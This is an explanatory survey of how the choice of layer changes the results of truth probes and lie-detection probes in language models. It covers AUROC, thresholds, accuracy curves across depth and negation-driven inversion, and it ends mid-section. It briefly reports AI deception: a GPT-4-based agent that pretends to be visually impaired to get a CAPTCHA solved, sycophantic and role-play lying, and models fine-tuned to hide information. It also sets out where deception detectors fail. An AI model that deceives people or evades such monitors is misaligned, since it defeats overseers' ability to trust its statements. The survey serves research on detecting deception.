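# How the choice of layer affects truth-probe and lie-detector results in language models

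## What a truth probe is and why a layer must be chosen

A truth probe is a small classifier that scores a statement as true or false using the numbers a language model computes internally, rather than the text it writes. Interest in these probes comes largely from cases where the text is misleading. Marks and Tegmark (2023) recall one in *The Geometry of Truth*, in which an agent built on GPT-4 got a person to solve a CAPTCHA by pretending to be visually impaired, after writing in its private notes that it should not reveal it was a robot. A model will not always write down such intentions, and a probe might detect the falsehood without them. A related tool, the lie-detection probe, scores whether a model's own answer is a lie.

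A language model processes its input in a stack of layers, often a few dozen. A probe of either kind usually takes its input from one of them, so whoever builds it has to choose a layer. If two probes are built by the same method from the same statements but at different layers, one may be nearly perfect on a test while the other ranks false statements above true ones on the same test.

### Tokens, layers and the residual stream

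Language models work on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. A transformer, the design behind most current language models, starts by turning each token into a vector, a long list of numbers. The vectors then pass through the layers in order. Every layer has an attention part, which moves information from one token's vector to another's, and a feed-forward part, which works on each token's vector separately. Both parts add their output to the existing vector instead of replacing it. In the notation of *A Geometric Perspective on Next-Token Prediction in Large Language Models* (2026), the vector after layer l is

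hₗ = hₗ₋₁ + (attention output) + (feed-forward output).

*A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls this running total the residual stream. The stream does no processing itself. It carries information between layers, and what one layer adds stays there unless a later layer removes it. The numbers in the stream at a given layer are the activations that a truth probe takes as input.

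There is one such vector per token, so a researcher must also decide which token to use. Because attention in these models runs in one direction, a token's vector can take in information only from that token and earlier ones. In "The city of Chicago is in Canada", the vector for "Chicago" cannot reflect the claim about Canada. Most truth probes use the last token's vector because it can reflect the whole sentence.

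Marks and Tegmark tested this by asking LLaMA-2-13B, an open model from Meta, whether the Chicago statement was true, then giving it the same prompt with "Toronto" in place of "Chicago". They copied single vectors from the Toronto run into the Chicago run, one token and one layer at a time, and measured how far each swap pushed the model's answer from "FALSE" towards "TRUE". Swaps had an effect at the city name, as expected, and at the position where the model gives its answer. They also had an effect at the end of the statement, on its last word and the full stop. Marks and Tegmark preferred the full stop for their probes because vectors over the last word sometimes grouped statements by that word (such as all those ending in "China"), regardless of whether they were true.

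For lie detection, the choice of token is less settled because a reply can contain many tokens. Some probes average their scores over the whole reply. Others use the token that marks the end of the reply, or the token of the model's yes-or-no answer to a follow-up question ("did you lie?").

### From activations to a score

A linear probe at layer l multiplies each number in the vector by a weight, adds up the results and adds a constant:

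sₗ(x) = wₗ · hₗ(x) + bₗ

Here x is the statement, hₗ(x) is its activation vector at layer l, wₗ is the list of weights and bₗ is the constant. A sigmoid function, σ(s) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˢ), converts the score to a number between 0 and 1, which can be treated as the probability that the statement is true. The weight vector wₗ is the truth direction at that layer, so an activation that lies further along it gets a higher score. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (Poulis, Crovella and Terzi, 2026) uses a slight variant that first subtracts the average training activation and leaves out the constant. The paper's main model, Llama-3.1-8B, has activation vectors of 4,096 numbers, so each of the paper's probes on it has 4,096 weights.

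Researchers mostly find the weights in one of two ways. One is logistic regression, which adjusts them step by step until the predicted probabilities fit the training labels as well as possible. Because it uses whatever helps separate the training examples, the direction it finds can differ from the one along which the model represents truth.

The weights of a difference-of-means probe are the average activation on true statements minus the average activation on false ones. On the larger LLaMA-2 models, Marks and Tegmark found this probe about as accurate as logistic regression, and in most of their tests, adding its direction to the activations influenced the model's answers more than adding the logistic regression direction did.

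### AUROC, accuracy and the threshold

Suppose a probe scores ten statements, six of them true and four false, as follows.

| Score | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.85 | 0.80 | 0.75 | 0.70 | 0.65 | 0.60 | 0.55 | 0.30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Statement | true | true | true | true | true | false | false | true | false | false |

Turning scores into verdicts requires a threshold. With a threshold of 0.5, the probe labels all six true statements as true, but also three of the four false ones. Its accuracy, the share of correct verdicts, is 7 out of 10. Balanced accuracy is the average of the success rates on the two classes. Here those rates are 100% on true statements and 25% on false ones, so balanced accuracy is 62.5%. Balanced accuracy is safer when the classes are uneven, because a probe that called every statement true would score 60% accuracy on this set but only 50% balanced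 accuracy.

AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) is the chance that a randomly picked true statement scores higher than a randomly picked false one, so it needs no threshold. The table contains 6 × 4 = 24 such pairs. The true statement scores higher in all but two of them, where the true statement at 0.60 is paired with the false ones at 0.70 and 0.65. The AUROC is therefore 22/24, or about 0.92. Moving the threshold to 0.72 raises accuracy to 9 out of 10 but does not change the AUROC.

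An AUROC of 0.5 is chance. Below 0.5, the probe is inverted, meaning that it tends to rank false statements above true ones, and at 0 it always does. Jayabahu (2026) points out in *The Truth Was Never Gone* that an inverted probe still carries information, because reversing its scores turns an AUROC of a into 1 − a. However, a user has to know that the probe is inverted to make this correction.

A probe that ranks examples well can still classify them poorly in practice. Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026), in *Did you lie?*, tested lie detectors on models that they had fine-tuned to hide something, such as a fixed assumption about the user's gender. On these models, one widely used type of probe had a median AUROC of 0.75 but a median balanced accuracy of 0.52, barely better than chance. They had set its threshold to flag 1% of ordinary replies, and that threshold did not suit the new material.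 In *AgentDecept* (2026), a benchmark of deceptive behaviour in AI agents, a probe for falsification reached an AUROC of 0.979. It caught 56.8% of the positive cases when the threshold allowed false alarms on 2% of neutral turns, but 18.9% when the limit was 1%.

When Cooney and colleagues re-ran an earlier, much-cited deception probe, they found that its released code set the threshold from the scores of individual tokens, although the probe judged each reply by the average score of its tokens. Correcting this cut the detection rate from at least 96% to 73.2%. A threshold applies only to one probe at one layer, because the weights and activations differ between layers and nothing puts the scores on a common scale.

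### Truth probes and lie-detection probes

A truth probe predicts whether text that the model reads, but does not itself assert, is true. For example, the model processes "The city of Boston is in the United States", and the label records whether the sentence is true. A lie-detection probe is applied to the model's own answer, and the label depends on the model as well as on the facts. Cooney and colleagues count a statement as a lie only if it is false and the model believes it to be false, which excludes honest mistakes.

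Researchers can't directly observe what a model believes, so they infer it from behaviour. In the lie-detection study in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (2026), models were told either to be truthful or to deceive when judging simple statements. A reply counted as a lie only if the model was told to deceive and misjudged a statement that it otherwise judges correctly. Each training example is therefore a whole exchange, containing both the question and the reply.

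Probes trained on the same facts can perform differently depending on the set-up. In *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026) trained two probes on the same statements about cities and Spanish vocabulary, with factual truth as the label. For the "Truth" probe, they fed Llama 3.3 70B the bare statements. For the "Lie" probe, they inserted each statement as the model's reply to a request for a fact and took the activations at the marker that closes the reply. They tested both probes on answers the model had written itself, either as a normal assistant or while playing a character such as a flat-earther. The Truth probe had an AUROC of 0.63 and the Lie probe 0.90. Because the character prompt alone could reveal which answers were false, they repeated the test with true and false answers under the same character prompt, and the AUROCs were almost the same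 (0.61 and 0.89). It is hard to tell from this comparison how much of the difference between the probes comes from the chat format and how much from the change of token.

Neither kind of probe directly measures belief. A probe's score depends on whatever separated the two classes in its training data, and many properties other than truth can do that. *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (2026) acknowledges that truth probes may track how coherent or probable a text is. Marks and Tegmark had earlier tried to rule this out by training a probe only to distinguish probable from improbable text. It did well on datasets where true statements are also the probable ones and worse than chance on datasets where they are not, so their truth probes were tracking more than how probable a statement is.

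Instruction-following is a harder confound to remove. Von Klinski and colleagues asked for the sum of 7 and 6 in square brackets, then tested the probes on a correct answer in the wrong format, "(13)", and a wrong answer in the right format, "[11]". On tests of this kind, the Truth probe had an AUROC of 0.07 and the Lie probe 0.11, which means that both ranked false answers in the requested format above true answers in the wrong format about 90% of the time.

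Jayabahu gives the general reason using a game in which a model should report a secret bit (a 0 or a 1) truthfully to an ally and falsely to a rival. On ally trials the true answer always matches the answer the task calls for, so a probe trained only on those trials could be tracking either, and more ally trials would not show which. On one model that lied to rivals every time, such a probe scored an AUROC of 0.006 on rival trials at the final layer. A probe trained on both kinds of trial scored 1.000 on the same activations, so the true bit could be decoded from them. Jayabahu does not claim that the model believes the bit or uses it. *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (2024) sets several requirements that an internal representation must meet to usefully play the role of a belief, and a good probe score alone does not meet them. Cooney and colleagues tested four detectors and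 concluded that current methods cannot support high-confidence claims about what a model believes.

### Training, validation and test data

A probe with thousands of weights can fit a few hundred statements without learning anything general, so researchers split their data into three sets. They fit the weights on the training set and use the validation set to make other choices, such as how strongly to penalise large weights or which layer to use. They then report the probe's score on the test set, which should play no part in fitting the weights or making those choices.

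Poulis and colleagues split their 1,594 statements about cities into 1,116 for training and 478 for testing. They report results for every layer, so they did not need a validation set to choose one. Cooney and colleagues had to choose a layer, so they generated about 3,000 separate examples to select it, with questions and prompts that do not appear in the roughly 5,000 examples used for evaluation.

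A random split between training and test data is not always enough. The lie-detection data in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* contain 6 to 12 exchanges about each of about 450 statements. If exchanges about the same statement appeared in both the training and test sets, a probe could score well by recognising the statement. The paper splits the data by statement, with 70% for training and 30% for testing. A transfer test is stricter still because it uses a kind of data that was absent from training, such as negated sentences when the probe was trained on affirmative ones, or a new type of lie.

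### One probe for every layer

Layer-by-layer probing goes back to Alain and Bengio's *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* (2016). They trained a separate linear classifier at each layer of image classifiers to predict what the picture showed, without altering the network. They compared these probes to thermometers placed at many points. In ResNet-50, a standard image network, the probes' error rate fell almost continuously, from 99% at the input to 31% after the last block of layers.

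Alain and Bengio's explanation for that result is that a linear probe measures how accessible information is. Processing cannot add information about a picture that was not already in the pixels, but it can make that information easier to extract. Their example is a photograph of a lion printed next to the same file as raw computer code. The code contains at least as much information, but only the photograph would help someone who had to react quickly. Likewise, a layer where a truth probe fails may contain everything needed to judge the statement, in a form that a weighted sum cannot extract. In a language model, later layers can also add information to the vector being probed, because the probe uses one token's vector and attention keeps bringing in information from earlier tokens.

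Unlike probes on image classifiers, which improve steadily with depth, truth probes often do best somewhere in the middle of a language model. An image classifier's last layer has to separate the same classes that the probe predicts, whereas a language model's last layer serves to predict the next token.

Llama-3.1-8B has 32 layers. Probing all of them means training 32 probes, each with its own weights and test score. A single reported score, such as an AUROC of 0.95, is therefore one of 32 results, and if the researcher picked that layer because it scored highest on the test set, the figure is likely to be too high.

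## How probe accuracy rises, peaks and falls across layers

If a researcher trains a separate truth probe on each layer, accuracy usually starts near chance and rises through the early layers. It often peaks around the middle layers, then stays level or drops slightly. The task, the wording of the prompt and the model's training all change this pattern, so a layer that works well for one kind of statement can be too early for another.

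### Simple facts early, arithmetic and counting late

Poulis and colleagues measured how probe accuracy changes across layers in four instruction-tuned models: Llama-3.2-3B (28 layers), Llama-3.1-8B (32), Gemma-2-2B (26) and Gemma-2-9B (42). They assembled nine sets of statements, six about the locations of cities and three about arithmetic. A statement's difficulty depended on how many steps it took to check. At every layer, they trained a probe on one set and tested it on unseen statements from the same set. These are the results for Llama-3.1-8B.

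| Task | What the statement requires | AUROC on the same task |
|---|---|---|
| F0 | One city's country | Near-perfect from layer 8 |
| F1 | The same, with "not" | Near-perfect in early to middle layers |
| F2 | Two such facts joined by "and" | Near-perfect in early to middle layers |
| F3 | How many of two cities are in a country | Near-perfect in early to middle layers |
| F4 | How many of five cities are in a country | Rises late, to about 0.75 |
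| F5 | Counts for two countries in a list of six cities | Rises late |
| A1 | One operation, such as 37 + 15 = 52 | Jumps at a much later layer than F0 |
| A2 | Two operations | Jumps at a much later layer than F0 |
| A3 | Three operations | Rises late |

Poulis and colleagues explain the gap by arguing that a model can retrieve a city's country from what it learned in training, but has to calculate a sum before it can represent whether the stated result is right. Earlier research places that calculation in the middle to late layers. The number of steps can't fully explain the gap, because A1 has only one operation and still becomes readable much later than F2, which combines two facts.

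A model could solve F3, which looks like a counting task, by checking each of the two cities separately. To find the list length at which counting becomes a problem, Poulis and colleagues made versions of F4 with three and four cities. The score dropped at three cities and fell only slightly further with longer lists.

The low scores on F4 could have more than one explanation. The labels record the correct answer, but the study does not compare probe scores with the models' own accuracy on each task. If a model counts badly, no layer contains the correct answer for a probe to read. The difference between simple facts and counting appears in all four models, so it is not specific to Llama-3.1-8B.

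### When the prompt asks for a judgement

Those curves come from statements presented alone. Poulis and colleagues also put the question "Is the following correct?" before each statement and the word "Answer:" after it, then trained new probes on the last token of the longer prompt.

Adding the question delayed the rise in probe accuracy, most of all for arithmetic. On A1 and A2, accuracy climbed gradually instead of jumping sharply, and peaked only in the final layers. On A3, the probes scored lower than they had without the question. Accuracy on F0, F1 and F2 was still almost perfect by the middle layers. F3 became readable in a later layer than before, and scores on F4 and F5 fell.

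The change of token may cause the delay. With a bare sum, the probe reads the last token of the stated result, but with the question it reads the end of "Answer:", and attention has to carry the information there. Two control prompts of the same length help check this. The first put the meaningless words "Green table running bright." before the statement and "Answer:" at the end. Its curves closely resembled those for bare statements, so neither the extra length nor the new final token accounts for the delay. The second began with "Read the following sentence." and did shift the curves, so an instruction can move them even if it doesn't mention correctness.

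A layer sweep on bare statements may therefore not identify a good layer for a probe that will read question prompts. The risk is small for simple facts and large for arithmetic.

### Curves for other models and targets

Adarsh, Maistro and Lioma (2026), in *How Context Shapes Truth*, used a different set-up and also found that accuracy was usually low in the early layers and peaked in the middle ones. They told four models of 3 to 12 billion parameters to write text that either supported or refuted a statement, and took the activations just before the first word of the reply. They labelled each example by whether the model had been told to take the true side. The statements covered political and scientific claims, film plots, company lobbying and other subjects. They trained four kinds of probe: logistic regression, a linear support vector machine (another way of fitting a weighted sum),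 difference of means, and a small neural network.

Probes for properties closely related to truth often have similar curves. In *Falsehood and Impossibility Are Different Directions in an AI's Representation of Language*, a 2026 paper on philosophical statements, a probe for whether a statement is coherent starts at a balanced accuracy of 0.50 before the first layer, reaches 0.69 at layer 12 and 0.79 at layer 18, and ends at 0.76. In *Knowledge Knows, Verbalization Tells*, Xiros, Zoumpoulidi and Paraskevopoulos (2026) trained probes to predict whether a maths problem has a solution. In most of their models, scores peaked in the middle to late layers, such as layer 16 of 32 in Llama-3.1-8B, then levelled off or dropped slightly.

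The drop in the late layers can be tiny. In *Code Correctness Is Linearly Decodable from LLM Hidden States Before Generation*, Di Cicco (2026) used Qwen3-4B's hidden state at the last prompt token to predict whether the model would solve a programming task. Across 444 tasks, the cross-validated AUROC was 0.878 at layer 30 and 0.873 at layer 36, the last layer. That difference is smaller than the uncertainty Di Cicco reports for the overall result, about 0.008. The study covers only layers 29 to 36, so it cannot show whether an earlier layer would have done better.

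Probe accuracy doesn't always fall in later layers. *DePass* (Hong, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) trained probes on six Llama and Qwen models to tell truthful prompts from untruthful ones. The untruthful prompts placed a false sentence, presented as information, before a question. Accuracy improved with depth and often passed 90% in the middle to late layers. These probes detect misleading context rather than the truth of a single statement.

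The curve can change with what the probe predicts, even when the model and the data stay the same. In *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026), the probe for whether Qwen3-1.7B answered a question correctly peaked in the middle of the network, while the probe that separated refusals from wrong answers kept improving up to the last layer, where its AUROC was 0.944. For correct answers to one group of questions, scores varied so little across nearly all layers that the position of the peak meant little.

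How accuracy changes across layers also depends on the model. *Do LLMs differentiate linguistic traits internally?* (2026) compares two small models on telling idiomatic sentences from literal ones. In Llama-3.2-1B, accuracy rose to 0.975 and stayed high through the last layer. In Gemma-3-1B, it was highest at the input, at 0.85, and fell to near chance by the last layer. Some curves also rise more than once. *On the Persistent Effects of Lexicality in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that scores on general tests of sentence meaning rise, dip at intermediate depth and recover near the top. Neither study concerns truth, but both give reason not to assume that the best layer is at the same depth in different models.

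### Accuracy on the training task and transfer to other tasks

A fall in accuracy means different things depending on the test data. If the probe is tested on the kind of statement it was trained on, a fall means that true and false statements are harder to separate linearly at that layer. In a transfer test, where the statements are of a different kind, the two classes may be as easy to separate as before, but along a direction that the probe did not learn from its training data.

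Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026), in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, trained probes on one type of claim and tested them on another. The five types were definitions, facts about the world, logic, fiction and ethics. The AUROCs from these tests, averaged at each layer, peak at intermediate layers and then decline. Probes from late layers therefore transfer less well between types, but those layers may still distinguish true from false claims within each type.

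The secret-bit game described earlier is an extreme case. The bit could be read perfectly at the final layer, but the probe trained only on ally trials failed completely on rival trials at that layer.

Transfer can also improve with depth. Poulis and colleagues trained probes on F0 that scored almost perfectly on their own task from layer 8. At that layer, however, the probes gave inverted readings on negated statements, and they generalised well to these statements only in the middle layers. The researchers also applied probes trained on bare arithmetic to prompts containing the question. Scores dropped sharply at the layers where arithmetic first becomes readable, but the drop was smaller in later layers.

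For some pairs of tasks, probes transfer well in two separate ranges of layers. Ying and colleagues also studied sycophantic lying, in which a model abandons its original answer to agree with the user. In most of their models, transfer between sycophantic lying and the five types of truth peaked once in the middle layers and again in the late ones. A probe's scores on its own training task don't reveal this pattern, because they may stay near 1.0 across twenty layers even when the probe transfers well from only some of them.

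### Base models, chat models and fine-tuning

A base model has only learned to predict text, and further training turns it into a chat model that follows instructions. Ying and colleagues compared the base and chat versions of four models from the Llama and Qwen families. The best layer for transfer was the same in both versions of every model, but accuracy fell more steeply after that layer in the base version. In the largest model, they tested only every fifth layer, so they would have missed a shift of a few layers.

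Training for long step-by-step reasoning seems to raise probe accuracy. Xiros and colleagues compared ordinary instruction-following models with reasoning versions from the same family, and probes scored higher on the reasoning versions at most depths. For probes predicting whether a problem has a solution, the AUROC was 0.790 on the ordinary Qwen3-4B and 0.872 on its reasoning version. The comparison gives little evidence about whether the peak moves, because they used one layer for both versions, partly to make them easier to compare.

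The most extreme early rise appears in *Linear Separability of Activation Representations after Supervised Fine-Tuning on Incorrect Responses* (Zolfaghari, 2026). Zolfaghari fine-tuned one copy of each of five models on correct answers and another on plausible wrong ones. A probe for telling the two copies' activations apart reached an AUROC of 1.000 within the first three layers in four of the five models, far earlier than any probe for arithmetic and earlier than most for simple facts.

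Those early layers probably did not yet represent which answers were false. The two classes came from differently fine-tuned copies of the model, so the probe could succeed by detecting which copy it was reading. Zolfaghari checked this by fine-tuning two more copies on random subsets of data unrelated to honesty. A probe separated these control copies with an AUROC of 0.99 to 1.00 from the first layer. The direction that separated them was nearly perpendicular to the one that separated the "honest" and "dishonest" copies, which is some evidence that the original probe used more than a general trace of fine-tuning. But the AUROC could not measure how much more, because the scores were already near their maximum.

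Two other results are evidence against reading the early peak as a truth signal. Before fine-tuning, when all of a probe's activations came from a single model, probes at each model's best layer scored only between 0.72 and 0.84. And when Zolfaghari reworded the questions, probes trained on the original wording fell to between 0.52 and 0.59. A peak at layer 1 is a reason to look for some simpler difference between the classes.

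### Why accuracy might fall in late layers

The usual explanation for the fall is that late layers turn towards predicting the next token, since the model converts the final layer's output into a score for every possible next token. If the input is "The city of Chicago is in Canada.", the next token may well be a line break or the start of a new sentence, whether or not the statement is true. The statement's truth is then of little use for prediction at that position. This explanation is incomplete, though, because whatever a layer adds to the residual stream stays there by default. For accuracy to fall, later layers would have to cancel the truth signal or add so much else that the signal becomes hard to detect with a probe.

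Several of the curves fit this account. When Poulis and colleagues asked whether a sum was correct, the verdict became relevant to the next token, and the scores for A1 and A2 peaked in the final layers. A refusal begins with different words from a wrong answer, and the probe that separates the two on Qwen3-1.7B also did best at the end of the network. The prompts in Hong and colleagues' study end with "The answer is:", and false information in them often changes the answer, so the two classes can be expected to differ in late layers there too. On one dataset, false information cut the accuracy of Llama-2-7B-chat from 57.5% to 10.2%.

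Other evidence fits the next-token account less well. For simple facts, Poulis and colleagues found that truth directions are more similar across late layers than across early ones, even for bare statements. This looks more like the signal stabilizing than being removed. Di Cicco suggests the next-token account and Adarsh and colleagues take it from earlier work, but neither study tests it. A direct test would keep the statements and labels fixed, change only whether the next token depends on the truth, and check whether the late decline disappears when it does. The question prompts come close to this, but Poulis and colleagues used them to study when truth becomes readable, not why it might later become less readable.

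A second possibility is that the information survives in a form that a linear probe can't extract. If so, a more flexible probe should stay accurate in the layers where the linear probe's accuracy falls. In *Model Internals Speak Volumes* (2026), a small neural network beats a linear probe on a four-way classification task at layer 8 of GPT-OSS-20B, with a balanced accuracy of 0.772 against 0.718. But that task is unrelated to truth, and a result from such an early layer can't explain a decline in late ones.

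For truth itself, Adarsh and colleagues found the opposite, with neural-network probes performing worse than linear ones. This doesn't support the idea of a hidden non-linear signal, but it doesn't rule one out, because their datasets had between 500 and about 1,700 statements each and a flexible probe may overfit so few examples.

The third explanation concerns the probe's settings. Logistic regression usually includes a penalty on large weights, and the effect of that penalty depends on the scale of the activations. Leaving out the constant term, the probe minimises

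L(w · h) + λ‖w‖²

where L measures how badly the scores fit the training labels, ‖w‖² is the sum of the squared weights and λ sets the strength of the penalty. Activations tend to get larger with depth as layers add to the residual stream. Suppose that a later layer has the same activations as an earlier one, only c times larger. To produce the same scores, the probe needs weights c times smaller, and they cost c² times less. With activations ten times larger, the same λ is in effect a hundred times weaker.

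A fixed λ may therefore cause probes to underfit at early layers and overfit at late ones, which could change the shape of the curve even if truth were equally readable at every layer. Dividing each number in the activation vector by its standard deviation at that layer, or tuning λ separately for each layer, largely removes the problem. Poulis and colleagues used the same λ at every layer and centred the activations, but do not mention rescaling them. This could affect where a curve starts to rise, but it is unlikely to explain the difference between facts and arithmetic, because probes for both used the same settings at the same layers.

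Changing only the penalty can change the result of a comparison between base and chat models. Ying and colleagues found that sycophantic lying was less closely aligned with other types of truth in chat models than in base models, but in their two pairs of Qwen models, this difference appeared only with the stronger of two penalties. Their finding concerns alignment between types of truth rather than depth.

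Still, scale cannot explain every middle-layer peak. A difference-of-means probe has no penalty, and multiplying all the activations at a layer by the same number doesn't change how it ranks statements. Adarsh and colleagues included this kind of probe and report middle-layer peaks across all their models and datasets. Uneven growth could still make the probe less accurate, because a few activation values that grow much faster than the rest might dominate the difference between the averages. Di Cicco both rescaled the activations and tuned the penalty at each layer, which rules out a fixed penalty as the cause of the drop after layer 30, though that drop was small enough to need little explanation.

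None of these studies ran the same sweep with and without rescaling, so the effect of activation scale on the late decline remains a conjecture. The arithmetic behind the conjecture is certain, and testing it would only require training a second set of probes on rescaled copies of the activations already collected.

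## How the direction and sign of a truth reading change with depth

The direction that separates true from false statements changes with depth, and in early layers it depends on how the sentence is phrased. As a result, a truth probe can be right about nearly all statements of the kind it was trained on and, at the same layer, wrong about nearly all statements of another kind. In early layers, adding the word "not" is enough to cause this reversal.

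### Inversion on negated statements

The F0 probes described earlier fail in this way on F1. Poulis and colleagues trained them on affirmative statements, such as "The city of Paris is in France", whereas F1 contains negated statements, such as "The city of Paris is not in Australia". The revised version of the paper reports near-perfect accuracy on F0 in Llama-3.1-8B from layer 4, rather than layer 8. But the AUROC on F1 is close to 0 from layer 4 to layer 10 and recovers only in the middle layers.

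Such a complete inversion could happen if the early layers mostly represent whether the city and the country belong together. A probe trained on affirmative statements would then learn to give matching pairs, such as Paris and France, a high score. It would also give the false statement "Paris is not in France" a high score and the true statement "Paris is not in Australia" a low one. Marks and Tegmark suggested an explanation of this kind after plotting LLaMA-2-13B's activations on affirmative and negated statements at several depths. In early layers, the direction from false to true for affirmative statements was opposite to the one for negated statements. The two directions were perpendicular in later layers and aligned in still later ones.

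### The general and the polarity-sensitive direction

Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler (2024), in *Truth is Universal*, described the problem with two directions. They collected statements on six topics, including cities, Spanish vocabulary and chemical symbols, and made a negated version of each set. They then approximated the activation vector of each statement as

a ≈ μ + τ t_G + τ p t_P

Here μ is the average activation for the set the statement belongs to, τ is +1 for a true statement and −1 for a false one, and p is +1 for an affirmative statement and −1 for a negated one. The vector t_G is the general truth direction and t_P the polarity-sensitive one. Bürger and colleagues fitted both vectors to the activations by least squares.

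| Statement | Truth (τ) | Polarity (p) | Sign of t_G (τ) | Sign of t_P (τ × p) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paris is in France | +1 | +1 | + | + |
| Paris is in Australia | −1 | +1 | − | − |
| Paris is not in Australia | +1 | −1 | + | − |
| Paris is not in France | −1 | −1 | − | + |

The sign of t_G always matches the truth of the statement. The sign of t_P matches it for affirmative statements but is reversed for negated ones. When Bürger and colleagues classified statements on a topic left out of training, t_G was accurate on both kinds. t_P alone was highly accurate on affirmative statements, but its accuracy on negated ones was almost zero.

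The equation also predicts when a probe trained only on affirmative statements will be inverted. Between false and true affirmative statements, the average activation changes by 2(t_G + t_P), which is the weight vector of a difference-of-means probe. Between false and true negated statements, it changes by 2(t_G − t_P). The gap between the probe's average scores on true and false negated statements is therefore proportional to

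(t_G + t_P) · (t_G − t_P) = |t_G|² − |t_P|²

If t_P is longer than t_G, the gap is negative and the probe is inverted. If they are equally long, the AUROC should be about 0.5. If t_G is longer, the probe ranks negated statements correctly. Poulis and colleagues used logistic regression, which may not follow this formula exactly, but the same two directions raise or lower its scores.

Each direction's contribution at different layers is measured by its share of truth-related variance, which is the variation between true and false statements that remains after removing differences between topics and sentence forms.

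| Layer of Llama-3.1-8B | Share for t_P | Share for t_G |
|---|---|---|
| 7 | About 0.38 | About 0.1 |
| 12 | About 0.33 | About 0.33 |
| Middle layers | Shrinking | Larger than t_P |

If the two directions are roughly perpendicular, these shares are proportional to |t_P|² and |t_G|². The formula then gives inversion at layer 7, a score near chance around layer 12 and correct rankings after that, which fits both the measured AUROCs and Marks and Tegmark's plots. The cosine between the affirmative and negated truth directions would be about −0.6 at layer 7, zero at layer 12 and positive later. The fit is only approximate because the two directions together leave unexplained about half the truth-related variance at layer 7 and about a third at layer 12.

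The early-layer probes seem to capture the product of truth and polarity, which in these sentences amounts to whether the city and country match. Poulis and colleagues conclude that these probes mainly capture sentence polarity, but that wording is a little misleading. Every statement in F0 is affirmative, so a probe that only detected the word "not" would score 0.5 there.

### Why the layer mattered to the two-dimensional finding

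Bürger and colleagues concluded that true and false statements separate within a two-dimensional subspace, the plane that contains t_G and t_P, and that this holds across models. In each model they examined only the layer where true and false statements differed most, relative to the variation within each class. This was layer 12 in LLaMA3-8B, layer 14 in LLaMA2-13B and layer 16 in Gemma-7B.

Poulis and colleagues found the two directions equally strong at the same layer, layer 12, in the closely related Llama-3.1-8B. In that model, the polarity-sensitive direction dominates at layer 7, and the general direction dominates past the middle. A researcher studying layer 12 would therefore find two directions of similar strength, but this balance doesn't hold throughout the network. Poulis and colleagues interpret the plane formed by the two directions as a transitional stage in the model's processing.

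The way Bürger and colleagues chose their layers may have contributed to the similarity between models. For affirmative statements, t_G and t_P both separate true from false, so choosing the layer with the widest separation favours one where both are strong. They chose the layer this way for every model, so the similarity is weaker evidence for a universal two-dimensional structure than it first appears.

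Several of their results don't depend on the plane being the same at every depth. At layer 12, a single direction separated true from false statements for both polarities, including on topics absent from training. They built a classifier called TTPD around t_G and added a second direction to detect polarity, so the threshold could differ between affirmative and negated statements. TTPD reached 94% accuracy on unseen topics, about the same as logistic regression trained on the same mixture. On statements joined by "and" or "or", which were absent from both methods' training data, TTPD scored 75% and logistic regression 70%.

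They also applied these truth probes to replies that LLaMA3-8B itself wrote in role-play, for example as an estate agent with a reason to hide termites. TTPD correctly classified 90% of 49 clear lies and 99% of 55 clear truthful replies. Logistic regression correctly classified 57% of the lies, with large variation between training runs, and 91% of the truthful replies. The samples are small, and the first author sorted the replies by hand.

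Bürger and colleagues found that true and false comparisons, such as "Fifty-one is smaller than sixty-two", separate along t_G but not along t_P, as if they had no polarity. This is a further reason to treat t_G as a separate direction, because a pair of directions, one for affirmative and one for negated statements, would not describe these comparisons as well.

Their work also suggests a way to avoid inversion without using a deeper layer, which is to train the probe on equal numbers of affirmative and negated statements. The average difference between true and false statements is then proportional to (t_G + t_P) + (t_G − t_P) = 2t_G, so t_P cancels out. In principle this works at any layer, but at layer 7 t_G accounts for so little of the variance that the probe has less signal to detect.

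Together, t_G and t_P do not capture everything that distinguishes true from false statements. After Bürger and colleagues removed both directions from the activations, a new probe could still separate true from false statements about cities, but it did not generalize to other topics. A probe trained on a single topic can therefore rely on features specific to that topic, even when its training data include both affirmative and negated statements.

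### Similarity of directions between layers

Because every layer adds its output to the same residual stream, weight vectors from different layers have the same coordinates and can be compared directly. The usual measure is cosine similarity,

cos(w, v) = (w · v) / (|w| |v|)

which is 1 for vectors that point the same way, 0 for perpendicular ones and −1 for opposite ones. Two random vectors of 4,096 numbers typically have a cosine within about 0.02 of zero, so even a value of 0.1 is well above chance.

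For the simple factual tasks F0 to F3, Poulis and colleagues found that probes from early layers point in different directions. The directions change sharply in the middle layers and agree much more closely after that. They converge less for counting and arithmetic. Moving a factual probe by a few layers therefore probably gives a similar direction late in the network, but may give a very different one early on.

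Later directions also seem to be more general, within limits. At layer 25, a probe trained only on one-step sums ranked the statements in F0, F1 and F2 with an average AUROC of 0.96. But a probe trained at the same layer on lists of two cities scored 0.57 on lists of five, while a probe trained on the five-city lists scored 0.82. The layer contained usable information about the longer lists, but along a different direction.

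The prompt also changes the direction, even at a fixed layer. Probes trained on bare factual statements had directions almost perpendicular to those of probes trained on the same statements inside a question about correctness. Replacing the colon in "Answer:" with a full stop made little difference, but removing the word altogether brought the directions back close to those for bare statements. The nonsense prefix described earlier, also followed by "Answer:", gave an accuracy curve much like the one for bare statements, but its directions had low similarity to theirs in most layers. Similar accuracy curves are therefore poor evidence that two probes use the same direction.

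Low cosine similarity is also limited evidence, because two probes with quite different weights can agree on nearly every example. This can happen when activations hardly vary along some direction, since the weight a probe gives that direction then has almost no effect on its scores. A more direct test is to apply a probe trained at one layer to activations from another. Poulis and colleagues tested their probes only at the layers where they had trained them, but there is an experiment of this kind for another concept.

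In *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models*, Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues (2026) had Gemma-3-27B choose between pairs of tasks and converted its choices into a preference score for each task. They then trained a linear probe to predict that score from the model's activations at each of 20 layers between 3% and 95% of its depth.

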